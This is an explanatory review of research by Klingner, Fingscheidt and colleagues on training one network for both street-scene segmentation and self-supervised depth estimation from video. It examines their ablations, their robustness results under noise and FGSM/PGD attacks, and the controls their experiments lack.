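# Multi-task training with self-supervised depth for robust segmentation, by Klingner, Fingscheidt and co-authors

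## How can one network learn segmentation and depth together?

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or person, to every pixel of an image, and depth estimation assigns each pixel a distance. Automated driving systems use both to interpret street scenes from camera images, and both have to keep working in poor conditions. A neural network can lose accuracy because of sensor noise, an unfamiliar city, a new camera or an adversarial attack, which is a small change to the image computed to make the network fail. From 2020 on, Marvin Klingner, Tim Fingscheidt and co-authors at Technische Universität Braunschweig in Germany trained a single network on both tasks, using ordinary unlabelled video for the depth training. They reported that the segmentation became more accurate and more robust to noise and attacks.

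Fingscheidt came to the subject from speech processing and has headed TU Braunschweig's signal processing and machine learning group since 2006, according to the university's *Tim Fingscheidt* page. Klingner passed the doctoral examination there in August 2023 with a dissertation on multi-task and multi-domain learning for segmentation and depth estimation, according to the university's *Doctoral exam Marvin Klingner* page. Two papers from 2020 contain the basic ideas. Klingner, Termöhlen and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, introduced SGDepth, a system that uses segmentation mainly to improve depth estimation. Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt (2020), in *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training*, used a simpler version of the same network to improve segmentation with the help of depth estimation.

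### One encoder, two decoders

The network in both papers has a shared encoder and two decoders. The encoder's layers turn the image into features, which are grids of numbers that represent edges, textures and larger shapes. The encoder is a ResNet18, a small standard network, and in SGDepth it was first trained to classify photographs. Each decoder turns the features back into a full map of the image. The segmentation decoder outputs a probability for each class at each pixel, and the pixel is assigned the most probable class. The depth decoder outputs one value per pixel, which a fixed formula converts into a distance.

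The network learns segmentation from labeled images. Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes, has 2,975 training images in which people have marked the class of every pixel. The training loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, rises when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The standard score for segmentation is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union for one class is the number of pixels that have this class in both the prediction and the label, divided by the number that have it in at least one of the two. The mIoU is the mean over all classes. Every class counts equally, so a network that gets road and sky right still loses score if it misses the pedestrians.

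After training, a user who wants only segmentation can delete the depth decoder. The remaining network is the same size and runs at the same speed as a single-task baseline trained only on segmentation. Klingner and colleagues emphasize this, with some justification, because common defences against attacks filter the image first and tend to reduce accuracy on clean images.

### Depth from unlabelled video

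The network needs no labels to learn depth. The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to SfMLearner, Tinghui Zhou and co-workers' system for learning depth and camera motion together from single-camera video. SGDepth builds on a refined version, Monodepth2 (Clément Godard and co-workers, 2019).

Training works on three consecutive frames. From the middle frame alone, the network predicts a distance d for each pixel. A separate part of the system, the pose network, looks at the middle frame together with a neighbour and predicts how the camera moved between them: a rotation R and a shift s, six numbers in all. With these two predictions and the camera's known optics, which a matrix K describes, one can work out where any pixel u of the middle frame should appear in the neighbouring frame:

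u′ ∼ K (R · d K⁻¹u + s)

K⁻¹u is the direction from the camera through pixel u, and multiplying it by d gives a point in space. R and s convert that point to the neighbouring camera's coordinates, and K projects it back onto the image (the sign ∼ means "after dividing by the third coordinate"). The system then takes the colour at u′ in the neighbouring frame, blending the nearest pixels if u′ falls between them, and assigns it to u. Repeating this for every pixel rebuilds the middle frame from its neighbour's colours. The rebuilt frame looks like the real one if the distances and the camera motion are right. Errors in either take colours from the wrong places, and training adjusts the network to reduce the resulting mismatch.

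The photometric loss measures the mismatch. Writing x for the real middle frame and x̂ for a rebuilt one, Klingner and colleagues compute at each pixel

(0.85 / 2) · (1 − SSIM(x, x̂)) + 0.15 · |x − x̂|

The second term is the absolute difference in colour. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small patches (here 3 × 3 pixels) by brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 when they are identical. SSIM has most of the weight, so the comparison depends more on whether local patterns match than on exact colour values.

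The method rebuilds the current frame twice, once from the previous frame and once from the next. The loss keeps only the smaller of the two errors at each pixel, then averages over the image. This per-pixel minimum comes from Monodepth2 and deals with occlusion. If a lamp post hides a patch of wall in the previous frame but not in the next, the loss uses the error from the next frame, where the wall is visible.

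Colour matching cannot determine the depth of some pixels, because on a blank wall or an even stretch of asphalt, many different distances match equally well. A second term, the smoothness loss, therefore penalises differences in (inverse) depth between neighbouring pixels, but much less where the image itself changes sharply. This allows depth to jump at the outline of a car while encouraging it to vary gently across the door. The term has a weight of only 0.001, and in practice it mainly affects areas where the photometric loss provides little information.

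Video from a single camera also cannot show absolute size. If every distance and the camera's shift were twice as large, the frames would be identical. Before scoring a depth map, researchers therefore scale it so that its median matches the median of the true distances, which come from a laser scanner. The usual score is Abs Rel, the average of |predicted − true| / true. An Abs Rel of 0.10 means the distances are off by 10% on average.

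### Balancing the two tasks in the encoder

Training adjusts every weight in the network in small steps, using the gradient, which measures how fast and in which direction the loss changes with that weight. This is simple for each decoder, because its weights affect only one loss, but the encoder receives gradients from both tasks. These gradients may point in different directions, and they have no natural common scale, because the segmentation loss is computed from class probabilities and the depth loss from colour differences.

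The ordinary solution is to multiply each loss by a factor and add them up. Klingner and colleagues object that the factor then also scales the gradients inside the decoders, where there is no conflict to settle. They borrowed a different arrangement from earlier work on domain adaptation. The gradients run at full strength through their own decoders, and the scaling happens only where they enter the encoder:

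g_total = (1 − λ) g_depth + λ g_seg

The gradient scaling factor λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets segmentation's share of the encoder's updates. For SGDepth, 0.1 worked best in trials, so depth's share is 0.9.

The network can learn the two tasks from different images. In SGDepth, the labelled images come from Cityscapes and the video comes from KITTI, another dataset of German street scenes. Each training step combines labelled images and video frames into one batch, passes the whole batch through the encoder, and then sends the labelled half to the segmentation decoder and the video half to the depth decoder.

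### Moving objects

The rebuilding step assumes that only the camera moves, but other vehicles constantly violate this assumption. If the car in front drives at exactly the camera's speed, it keeps its size and position from frame to frame, as a mountain on the horizon would. The photometric loss is then smallest when the network places the car extremely far away. An oncoming car shifts more between frames than a parked car at the same distance, and the network can account for the extra shift only by placing the car too near.

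Monodepth2 has an automatic mask that helps with the first case, but Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Robust Driving Perception* that it works only for objects that match the observer's speed. Other groups had modelled each object's motion separately, which makes the geometry much more complex. SGDepth more simply excludes the pixels that cause the problem.

SGDepth uses segmentation to decide which pixels to leave out of the photometric loss. It treats all people and vehicles as dynamic-class objects, meaning objects that can move, whether or not they are moving at the time. The network segments all three frames, and the system projects the two neighbouring label maps onto the middle frame with the same geometry it uses for the colours. The loss then excludes any pixel that shows a dynamic-class object in the middle frame or in either projected map. The projected maps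 are needed because a moving car corrupts the loss both where it is and where the projection wrongly puts it.

Taken alone, this goes too far. The network would never receive any photometric signal about the distance of a car or a pedestrian, which are the things a driving system most needs to place correctly. But many cars are parked, and a parked car obeys the static-world assumption as well as a building does. The remaining problem is to find the frames in which the cars are parked, and SGDepth does so by measuring how well the label maps agree:

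Λ = (pixels that are dynamic-class in both maps) / (pixels that are dynamic-class in at least one map)

Λ measures the overlap between the segmentation of the middle frame and the projected segmentation of a neighbouring frame, averaged over the two neighbours. The projection accounts for the camera's motion, so a parked car appears in the same place in both maps and Λ is close to 1. If a car is driving, its position differs between the maps and Λ drops. Frames with Λ above a threshold count as static, and the system trains on them without the mask.

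Klingner and co-authors choose what share of frames may go unmasked and set the threshold to match. In the full method, this share is zero after epoch 30 of 40 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), then grows steadily until the last epoch uses no mask. The most static frames are unmasked first. This schedule is meant to let the network learn from the cleanest examples first and add noisier ones later.

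The test is fairly crude because it classifies whole frames. When a bus drives past a row of parked cars, the test can exclude the parked cars along with the bus, or keep the bus along with the parked cars. It also relies on the predicted depth, so a parked car could appear to be moving if the network badly misjudges its distance. Still, the test needs no extra network or labels, and others adopted it quickly. *SynDistNet* (2020) applied the same masking to the strongly curved images of fisheye cameras, again so that the network would learn the distance of cars from parked examples rather than moving ones.

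### What each part contributes

Klingner and colleagues added the components one at a time (an ablation) to separate their effects. They tested depth on the 200 test images of the KITTI split, which have labels for both tasks, and tested segmentation on the same images and on the Cityscapes validation set.

| Training | mIoU, Cityscapes (%) | mIoU, KITTI (%) | Depth error (Abs Rel), KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
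| Segmentation alone | 63.3 | 43.1 | – |
| Depth alone | – | – | 0.108 |
| Both, losses simply added | 55.6 | 42.6 | 0.105 |
| With scaled gradients | 67.7 | 48.6 | 0.102 |
| With all dynamic-class objects masked | 67.6 | 48.3 | 0.106 |
| With the threshold for static frames | 68.2 | 51.6 | 0.099 |
| Full method, with the schedule | 67.7 | 50.1 | 0.097 |

Joint training can make segmentation worse. When the losses are simply added, the Cityscapes segmentation score falls almost eight points below the single-task baseline, even though depth improves slightly. Scaling the gradients raises the score to more than four points above the baseline and accounts for nearly all of the improvement on Cityscapes. The masks add at most half a point there, which may be chance, since the table has only one figure per variant and no spread over repeated runs.

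It is less clear that the placement of the scaling factor caused the improvement. Between the third and fourth rows, the factor moved to the entrance of the encoder, but the balance also changed from equal parts to one part segmentation and nine parts depth. Klingner and co-authors trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a constant factor on a decoder's gradients largely cancels out. Weighting the losses one to nine would therefore have sent the encoder the same mixture of gradients and left the decoders learning at nearly the same pace. This makes the balance the likelier cause, though the ablation lacks the run with losses weighted in that ratio that would settle it. It is also not obvious why segmentation should improve when its gradients have less weight in the encoder. Its raw gradients may be much larger than those from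 depth, in which case λ = 0.1 would make the two contributions more equal.

The depth results support the reasoning about parked cars. Masking every dynamic-class object raises the error from 0.102 to 0.106, since the network no longer learns how far away cars are. Letting it learn from static frames reduces the error to 0.099, and the schedule reduces it to 0.097, about a tenth below the error of depth training alone. The schedule slightly lowers segmentation accuracy, so the best model for depth is not the best model for segmentation.

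These gains also start from a modest baseline. The same comparison lists 75.5% on Cityscapes for a dedicated segmentation network by Marin Oršić and co-workers, well above what SGDepth reached even with a larger encoder (70.7%). The result is good evidence that depth training can help a small network, but weaker evidence that it can help a strong one.

### Results on the standard depth benchmark

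Most work on self-supervised depth reports results on another selection of KITTI images, the Eigen split, with 697 test images. At the common resolution of 640 × 192 pixels, SGDepth had an Abs Rel of 0.113, compared with 0.117 for depth training alone and 0.115 for Monodepth2. The improvement over depth training alone was larger at 1280 × 384 pixels, where Abs Rel fell from 0.113 to 0.107.

The step-by-step results for this split show no gain from masking moving objects, at least by this measure. Scaled gradients alone reach 0.113. Masking all objects of dynamic classes worsens the figure to 0.116, and adding the threshold and schedule only brings it back to 0.113.

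The benchmark may be the reason for that. *On depth prediction for autonomous driving using self-supervised learning* (2024) scored moving and static objects separately and found that KITTI is biased towards static scenes, and that models that assume a rigid world did markedly worse on moving objects. An average over KITTI can hide most of that difference. *Disentangling Object Motion and Occlusion for Unsupervised Multi-frame Monocular Depth* (2022) ran its main experiments on Cityscapes instead, because it has many more moving objects. SGDepth's depth results all come from KITTI, so they don't fully support the claim in its subtitle that semantic guidance solves the dynamic object problem. Its example images show sharper outlines of cars and pedestrians, but these are only anecdotal evidence for the claim.

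Klingner and colleagues say the method requires training video with some frames in which dynamic-class objects stand still. Footage of city streets with parked cars easily meets this condition for cars. Motorway footage might not, and cyclists or pedestrians who stay still from one frame to the next are rarer than parked cars.

In July 2026, Zhu and colleagues reached 0.093 on the Eigen split at the same resolution without using segmentation, though their error on Cityscapes was still slightly higher for moving regions than for static ones. Liu and colleagues describe the field's shift toward depth foundation models, which are large networks trained on millions of varied images. In *Learning to Discriminate Scene Structures Makes Self-Supervised Depth Learning Scalable* (2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues trained a self-supervised model that also benefits from mixed training data, but it still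 trails supervised models on standard indoor datasets.

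## Does depth training make segmentation more robust to noise and attacks?

In their robustness paper, Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt used depth training only to improve segmentation, reversing the emphasis of SGDepth. Dan Hendrycks and co-workers had found in 2019 that an extra self-supervised task can make image classifiers more robust. Klingner and colleagues wanted to know whether the same holds for a network that labels every pixel.

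They compared single-task baselines, trained only on labelled Cityscapes images, with multi-task networks that also learned depth from 28,937 KITTI images. The multi-task networks did not use SGDepth's special treatment of moving objects. Both kinds trained for 40 epochs with twelve images per step. The baselines used twelve labelled images, while the multi-task networks used six labelled images and six from video.

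Neither network was trained on noisy or attacked images. The training images were altered only in routine ways, such as mirroring and small random shifts in brightness and colour. Any extra robustness is therefore a by-product of the added depth training. For the tests, the authors discarded the depth decoder and gave the remaining network perturbed versions of 500 Cityscapes validation images and 200 labelled KITTI images.

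### Four perturbations on one scale

Two of the perturbations are random. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every colour value, much as a camera sensor does in poor light. Salt-and-pepper noise sets a random subset of the pixels to 0 or 255, the lowest and highest brightness values.

The other two are adversarial attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and co-workers introduced, computes the attacked image in one step:

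x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(ȳ, y(x)))

Here x is the clean image, y(x) the network's output, ȳ the correct labels and J the segmentation loss. Training uses the gradient of this loss with respect to the network's weights, but the attack uses the gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓJ, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves up or down by exactly ε. To a first approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. A barely visible change can ruin the output because all the small changes work together to raise the loss, whereas the effects of random noise largely cancel out. The attacker needs full access to the network and, in this version, the correct labels.

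FGSM relies on the gradient at the clean image, which can be misleading farther from that image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is generally a stronger attack because it takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, while keeping the total change within a limit.

Each perturbation has its own natural setting, such as the standard deviation of the noise or the fraction of pixels replaced. To compare them, Klingner and colleagues define a common perturbation strength:

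ε = √( E‖r‖² / (H · W · C) )

In this formula, r is the change to the image, E is the average over images, H and W are the image's height and width, and C = 3 is the number of colour channels. So ε is the root-mean-square change in a colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. It equals the standard deviation for Gaussian noise and the step size for FGSM. For salt-and-pepper noise, the authors have to calculate it after perturbing the image. A few large changes can give the same ε as many small ones. On a mid-grey image, for example, replacing about one pixel in 250 gives ε = 8.

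Perturbations with equal ε also have equal signal-to-noise ratios, since this ratio is E‖x‖² / E‖r‖² and the images are the same in every test. If an attack does more damage than noise at the same ε, the cause must be the pattern of the change, not its overall size. The match is less certain for PGD, because its several steps can leave some colour values short of the limit. The paper presents ε as comparable across all four perturbations but shows this only for the three other than PGD.

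The networks also differ in their scores on clean images, so one that does better on noisy images may simply be better on all images. Klingner et al. therefore report the mIoU ratio Q, a network's mIoU on perturbed images divided by its mIoU on clean ones. A Q of 50% means that the network has lost half its score. Q accounts for the differences in clean scores, but readers have to multiply it by the clean score to see how good the segmentation still is.

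### Accuracy on clean images

The authors trained the multi-task network with several values of the gradient scaling factor λ, segmentation's share of the encoder's updates.

| Training | mIoU, Cityscapes (%) | mIoU, KITTI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation alone | 63.5 | 43.0 |
| With depth, λ = 0.1 | 67.4 | 49.6 |
| With depth, λ = 0.2 | 68.9 | 47.7 |
| With depth, λ = 0.5 | 67.4 | 34.7 |
| With depth, λ = 0.9 | 67.7 | 29.8 |

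Depth training improves the Cityscapes score at every λ in the table. The gains that Klingner and colleagues report, 5.4 points on Cityscapes and 6.6 on KITTI, come from two different networks, although the wording suggests one. The network with λ = 0.2 gains 5.4 points on Cityscapes and 4.7 on KITTI, while the network with λ = 0.1 gains 3.9 on Cityscapes and 6.6 on KITTI. Klingner and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for their main robustness tests.

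A poor choice of λ lowers the KITTI score far below the baseline, to 34.7% at λ = 0.5 and 29.8% at λ = 0.9, even though depth training for these networks included thousands of KITTI images. Cityscapes scores don't predict this drop. The networks with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5 both score 67.4% there but differ by 15 points on KITTI. The paper also compares values of λ on the same images it uses for its reported results, which tends to overstate the performance of the best λ.

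In a footnote, they say that they do not claim transfer to new domains and that Cityscapes is the dataset of interest. That is partly fair, but they also list a change of camera among the disturbances a network should withstand, and the KITTI score is the paper's closest test of that. Klingner and Fingscheidt later acknowledged the problem and, in a 2022 book chapter, replaced the hand-set λ with automatic weighting.

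The result for λ = 0.5 is also hard to reconcile with SGDepth's ablation, where adding the two losses gave only 55.6% on Cityscapes. The settings look nearly identical. The encoder receives half of each task's gradient with λ = 0.5 and all of it with added losses, so only the overall size of the gradient differs, and the Adam optimiser largely cancels that out. However, λ = 0.5 scores almost 12 points higher on Cityscapes but lower on KITTI, with 34.7% against 42.6% for the added losses.

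Neither paper explains the difference or gives the spread over repeated runs. Chance remains possible, but it doesn't look like the main cause, because the four multi-task networks in the table lie within 1.5 points of one another on Cityscapes and the two papers' baselines differ by only 0.2. Some undescribed difference in training seems more likely. The new result weakens the idea that SGDepth gained its Cityscapes accuracy from the one-to-nine balance between the tasks, because an equal balance does just as well here.

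### Results under noise and attack

The table gives the mIoU ratio Q on Cityscapes, in per cent, for the baseline and the multi-task network with λ = 0.1. The baseline's Gaussian noise figures are from Klingner and Fingscheidt's chapter. The chapter's baseline has the same clean and FGSM scores as the 2020 baseline, so the two are very probably the same network.

| ε | Gaussian noise, single-task | Gaussian noise, multi-task | FGSM, single-task | FGSM, multi-task |
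|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 63.8 | 73.6 |
| 0.5 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 57.0 | 67.8 |
| 1 | 98.6 | 99.4 | 51.0 | 63.5 |
| 2 | 93.7 | 97.0 | 43.9 | 59.9 |
| 4 | 75.1 | 87.5 | 29.6 | 52.2 |
| 8 | 44.7 | 61.4 | 9.6 | 31.9 |
| 16 | 18.4 | 28.0 | 2.4 | 14.5 |

Weak Gaussian noise hardly affects either network. The difference becomes clear from ε = 2 and is largest at ε = 8, where the baseline keeps 45% of its score (about 28% mIoU) and the multi-task network keeps 61% (about 41% mIoU). Klingner and colleagues found the same pattern for salt-and-pepper noise, and for both kinds of noise on KITTI. This is probably the most useful result in practice, since every camera produces some noise even without an attacker.

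FGSM does far more damage than Gaussian noise at the same strength. At ε = 1, Gaussian noise lowers the baseline's score by little more than 1%, while FGSM lowers it by almost half. Because both are measured on the same scale, this gap can't be explained by FGSM changing the image more.

Even at ε = 0.25, FGSM removes more than a third of the baseline's score and about a quarter of the multi-task network's. But an attack this weak matters little in practice, because ordinary image files store colour values as whole numbers, and rounding would erase a change of a quarter of a step. The attacker would have to alter the values after the system had read the image. From ε = 1 the changes survive rounding, and the multi-task network still has a clear advantage at that strength (63.5% against 51.0%).

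The multi-task network's relative advantage is largest under strong attacks. At ε = 8 its Q is more than three times the baseline's. These Q values correspond to a drop from 63.5% mIoU to about 6% for the baseline, and from 67.4% to about 21% for the multi-task network. The multi-task network still loses more than two thirds of its score, and a driving system could not rely on either output. At ε = 16 the baseline scores about 1.5% and the multi-task network about 10%.

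With depth training, an attack must be roughly twice as strong to reduce the network's score to about 30% of its original value. The multi-task network keeps 31.9% of its score at ε = 8, and the baseline keeps 29.6% at ε = 4. The factor is larger for weaker attacks. The multi-task network keeps 59.9% at ε = 2, while the baseline keeps less than that even at ε = 0.5.

All the multi-task figures in the table come from a single trained network. The authors repeated the FGSM test with two other networks, trained with λ = 0.3 and λ = 0.6, and found a similar gain in Q on Cityscapes, so the first result is less likely to be luck. On KITTI, as with clean images, the gain depended on a good choice of λ. The authors write that the other perturbations behaved the same way.

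### How strong were the attacks?

A score under attack is only an upper limit on robustness, because a stronger attack might lower it. This matters particularly for FGSM, a one-step attack, which a network can resist just because its gradients at the clean image don't point towards the damaging perturbations nearby. Klingner and colleagues themselves criticise other defences for relying on such gradient masking, which attackers can get around.

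They included PGD for this reason, and their curves show the multi-task network ahead of the baseline on both datasets. But they do not report how many steps the attack took, so readers cannot tell how hard the test was. PGD with two or three steps is only a little stronger than FGSM, while a hundred steps make it a much harder test.

*Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which appeared a month later, reports a comparable experiment on Cityscapes. Its networks shared a 16-layer encoder between a main task and auxiliary tasks, with a 6-layer decoder for each. The attacks on segmentation ran for 100 steps and included PGD, a variant with momentum, and Houdini, which targets the mIoU itself. Multi-task training improved segmentation under attack by 1.2 mIoU points and depth estimation by 11%, with little loss on clean images.

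This supports the direction of the Braunschweig result but not its size. Under FGSM at ε = 8, the multi-task network scored about 15 mIoU points higher than the baseline. The two papers use different networks, training and attack settings, so the number of attack steps may not explain the whole difference. Still, the small gain under long attacks is a good reason not to treat the FGSM figures as a measure of general robustness.

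Testing has since become more demanding. *TsallisPGD* (2026) compares a new attack with several others designed for or adapted to segmentation, running each for 300 iterations. The new attack ranked best on average over 21 combinations of dataset, network and attack strength, but not in every one. A network that withstands one strong attack may therefore still fail against another strong one.

### The missing comparison with adversarial training

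The 2020 experiments compare depth training only with a single-task baseline, which has no protection. The obvious alternative is adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked images with their correct labels. For noise, an even simpler control is to add noise to the training images. Klingner and his co-authors mention both as existing strategies but test neither, so their results show that depth training is better than no protection, but not whether it is better than these standard methods.

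Later work suggests that adversarial training is a strong alternative to depth training on Cityscapes. *Dynamic Divide and Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2021) showed that standard adversarial training makes segmentation networks more robust, and that a refined version (DDC-AT) improves on it. DDC-AT uses additional branches only during training so, like depth training, it adds almost no computation when the network is run.

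*SegPAR* (2026) tested networks with adversarial training, including DDC-AT, against an attack that changes only a few pixels and does not use the network's gradients. The training made networks substantially more robust on Cityscapes but only marginally more robust on VOC2012, which has smaller images, so its benefit evidently depends on the data too.

A clear attraction of depth training is that it can improve accuracy on clean images. *TsallisPGD* reports a clean mIoU of 68.6% for a standard Cityscapes model and 64.7% for its counterpart trained with DDC-AT, a loss of about four points. In the 2020 experiments, depth training with λ = 0.1 raised the clean score by about the same amount. The networks are different, so the comparison is only indirect, but a modest gain in robustness with no loss of accuracy could be worth having even if adversarial training protects better. The two methods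 could also be combined, and adding depth to an adversarially trained network would show whether it still helps alongside a stronger defence.

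## Does the gain come from the depth task or from the extra data?

The multi-task networks in the 2020 experiments learned depth as a second task, but their encoder also processed almost 29,000 KITTI images that the baseline did not use. Either difference could have made the segmentation more robust. If the gain comes from the images, a simpler task might work as well as depth, and perhaps no second task is necessary.

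### A network without depth gradients

When Klingner and colleagues set λ to 1, depth's share of the encoder's updates was zero. The depth decoder still trained, but it could not influence the features that the segmentation decoder uses. Even so, the network still did better than the baseline on clean Cityscapes images.

They attribute this to batch normalisation, a standard step that keeps the features in a network within a similar range. It replaces each feature value z with

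z′ = γ · (z − μ) / σ + b

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature over all positions in all images of the current batch, and training adjusts γ and b. After training, the network instead uses averages of μ and σ collected during training.

With SGDepth's procedure, six Cityscapes images and six KITTI images pass through the encoder together. If a feature has mean μ_C and standard deviation σ_C on the Cityscapes half, and μ_K and σ_K on the KITTI half, then for the whole batch

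μ = (μ_C + μ_K) / 2

σ² = (σ_C² + σ_K²) / 2 + (μ_C − μ_K)² / 4

The features of a Cityscapes image therefore depend on which KITTI images share its batch. The segmentation decoder is trained on these varying features, which may make it less sensitive to small shifts in them. Klingner and colleagues concluded that the benefit of multi-task training comes at least partly from the variety of the data.

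The network with λ = 1 saw half as many labelled images per step as the baseline. If an epoch means one pass through the labelled images, it also made twice as many updates in its 40 epochs. Some of its advantage could come from that.

The results at other values of λ support the same conclusion for Cityscapes, because λ changes the weight of the depth task but not the images. On Cityscapes, neither the clean score nor the gain under FGSM depended much on λ, but the clean KITTI score fell sharply as the depth task's weight decreased. Depth gradients evidently matter a great deal for segmenting images from KITTI, which supplied the video, and much less for segmenting Cityscapes.

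Klingner and colleagues report only clean accuracy for λ = 1. Attacking that network would have been easy and informative, since any robustness it gained could not have come from depth gradients in the encoder.

### Letting the network balance the tasks

Klingner and Fingscheidt (2022) returned to the question with a better experiment in *Improved DNN Robustness by Multi-task Training with an Auxiliary Self-Supervised Task*. They also replaced the hand-set λ with GradNorm, a method by Zhao Chen and co-workers that adjusts the task weights during training so that both tasks progress at a similar pace.

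GradNorm first measures how much of each task's initial loss remains. Dividing this fraction by the average for the two tasks gives r, which is above 1 for the task that is lagging behind. The method then adjusts the weights to reduce

|G_seg − Ḡ · r_seg^α| + |G_depth − Ḡ · r_depth^α|

G is the size of a task's weighted gradient in the last shared layer, and Ḡ is its average over the two tasks. The target for G is above Ḡ for the lagging task and below Ḡ for the other. Suppose the segmentation loss has fallen to 20% of its initial value and the depth loss to 60%. Then r is 0.5 for segmentation and 1.5 for depth. The target for depth is three times the target for segmentation with α = 1, and about 1.7 times with α = 0.5. After each step, GradNorm rescales the two weights so that they add up to 1.

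The user still has to choose α, but this seems far less risky than choosing λ. Klingner and Fingscheidt tried four values of α from 0.2 to 2, and all of them improved clean accuracy over the baseline, though a hand-set λ sometimes did better still. They also trained from the start with GradNorm's final weights held constant, which gave worse results. The best balance apparently changes during training, so a search for one ideal λ may miss it.

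### Depth training on the same or a different dataset

More importantly, Klingner and Fingscheidt changed the video. They trained some networks on KITTI video, as before (out-of-domain depth training), and others on video from Cityscapes itself (in-domain depth training). Each labelled Cityscapes image belongs to a short clip with 19 earlier and 10 later frames, so the 2,975 training clips contain almost 90,000 frames, about three times as many as the KITTI training set. If the number of images were decisive, in-domain training should have worked better.

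Under Gaussian noise at ε = 16, the baseline kept 18.4% of its clean score, while the networks trained with KITTI video kept between 27.5% and 33.3%, depending on α. In-domain training helped only up to ε = 4. Under stronger noise, the networks trained in-domain were about as robust as the baseline or less so.

The results under FGSM were less one-sided. At ε = 8, the baseline kept 9.6% of its score, the best out-of-domain network kept 33.4%, and the in-domain network, whose video came from Cityscapes, kept 21.8%. The in-domain network's gain over the baseline was therefore about half that of the best out-of-domain network.

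Klingner and Fingscheidt take these results to indicate that data from another domain, rather than the depth task itself, is mainly responsible for the added robustness. They add that self-supervision makes the data usable, since nobody has to label the video. This is a fair practical point, but the λ = 1 result weakens it, because KITTI images seemed to improve clean accuracy there just by passing through the encoder, which requires no second task.

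Their interpretation fits the noise results well. The in-domain networks learned the same task and had more frames available, yet they gained nothing under strong noise. Batch normalisation may explain this. Strong noise shifts the means and variances of the features, and a network trained on mixed batches from two datasets may tolerate such shifts better. Video from Cityscapes would add much less variation of this kind.

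For FGSM, the comparison doesn't show whether the gain comes from the depth task or the extra data. Half of the gain remained with in-domain training, but that training still adds unlabelled frames, so this half could come from the depth task, the additional frames or the smaller number of labelled images per step. The other half may not come from the new domain alone, because Cityscapes has more of the moving objects that mislead depth training, and the in-domain networks may have learned depth less well.

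### The missing controls

A few additional training runs could separate these explanations. The table compares them with the runs that the Braunschweig group reported.

| Training | Images added to the encoder's input | Depth gradients in the encoder | Robustness results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation alone | None | No | Yes |
| Depth from KITTI video | KITTI | Yes | Yes |
| Depth from Cityscapes video | Cityscapes | Yes | Yes |
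| KITTI images with λ = 1 | KITTI | No | Clean accuracy only |
| Another self-supervised task on KITTI | KITTI | No | No |
| Depth from the labelled frames only | None | Yes | No |

The run with another self-supervised task would use the same KITTI images but train the network to predict, for example, how far each image has been rotated. If this gave the same robustness as depth training, the geometry that the network learns from depth would not be the cause of the gain.

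Training depth from the labelled frames alone would test the opposite case, in which the encoder learns a new task without receiving new images. This is possible because depth training uses three frames but only the middle one has to pass through the shared encoder, and every middle frame could be one of the 2,975 labelled images. All the runs should also use the same number of labelled images per step and the same number of updates.

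### Extra tasks on the same images

Chengzhi Mao and colleagues at Columbia University came closer to such a control in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*. They trained all tasks on the same images, so any gain had to come from the tasks or their labels.

They begin with a theorem. A very small attack can raise the loss by an amount proportional to the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the image. If a network has M equally weighted tasks, this gradient is the average of M separate gradients, which partly cancel when they point in different directions. Suppose the gradients have a mean of zero and the same typical size, and every pair has correlation ρ. The theorem then makes the network's vulnerability proportional to

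√( (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M )

For two unrelated tasks (ρ = 0), the vulnerability is 71% of the single-task value. At ρ = 0.5 it is 87%, and at ρ = 1 a second task brings no benefit.

This doesn't explain the Braunschweig results, because the theorem concerns an attacker who tries to damage all tasks at once. The Braunschweig attacks targeted only segmentation, and the depth decoder had been removed, so the attacker did not have to compromise between the two gradients.

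The Columbia experiments are more relevant, because some of them also attacked segmentation alone. On Cityscapes, with each colour value changed by at most 4, the single-task network scored 26.4% mIoU under FGSM but only 10.2% under PGD with 100 steps. Adding image reconstruction, in which a decoder reproduces the input image, raised the PGD score to 11.2%, a gain of 1.0 point, which is close to the paper's overall gain of 1.2 points. Reconstruction needs no labels and involves no explicit geometry, so a gain this small does not seem to depend on depth.

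Depth helped more than reconstruction when combined with adversarial training. Under the Houdini attack, an adversarially trained network scored 17.1% alone, 17.4% with reconstruction and 19.5% with depth. This is some of the best evidence that the choice of task matters, and it suggests that depth can add to a stronger defence. However, the network learned depth from labels rather than video, so it received information that reconstruction could not provide.

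Mao's group also tested on Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes with labels for many tasks. Under a 50-step PGD attack, segmentation scored 13.4% when trained alone, 14.1% with reconstruction and 19.3% with depth, which gave the largest gain of ten additional tasks. These results appear to be strong evidence that the depth task itself helps.

A second depth task in the same experiment makes the result less convincing. The successful task used distance along the camera's viewing axis. The other used straight-line distance from the camera, which is almost the same information, yet segmentation reached only 14.9%. Such a large difference suggests that chance or the training settings had a considerable effect. The researchers also tried two weights for each additional task and kept the one that gave the more robust network, which favours the multi-task networks over a baseline with no such choice.

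### Some of the gains disappear under stronger attacks

In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (2021), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues repeated the Columbia study under a wider range of conditions. They also used Taskonomy and tested segmentation with depth, but left out Cityscapes because they considered it too uniform and easy to attack. They warn that adding tasks blindly or adjusting task weights gives "a false sense of robustness".

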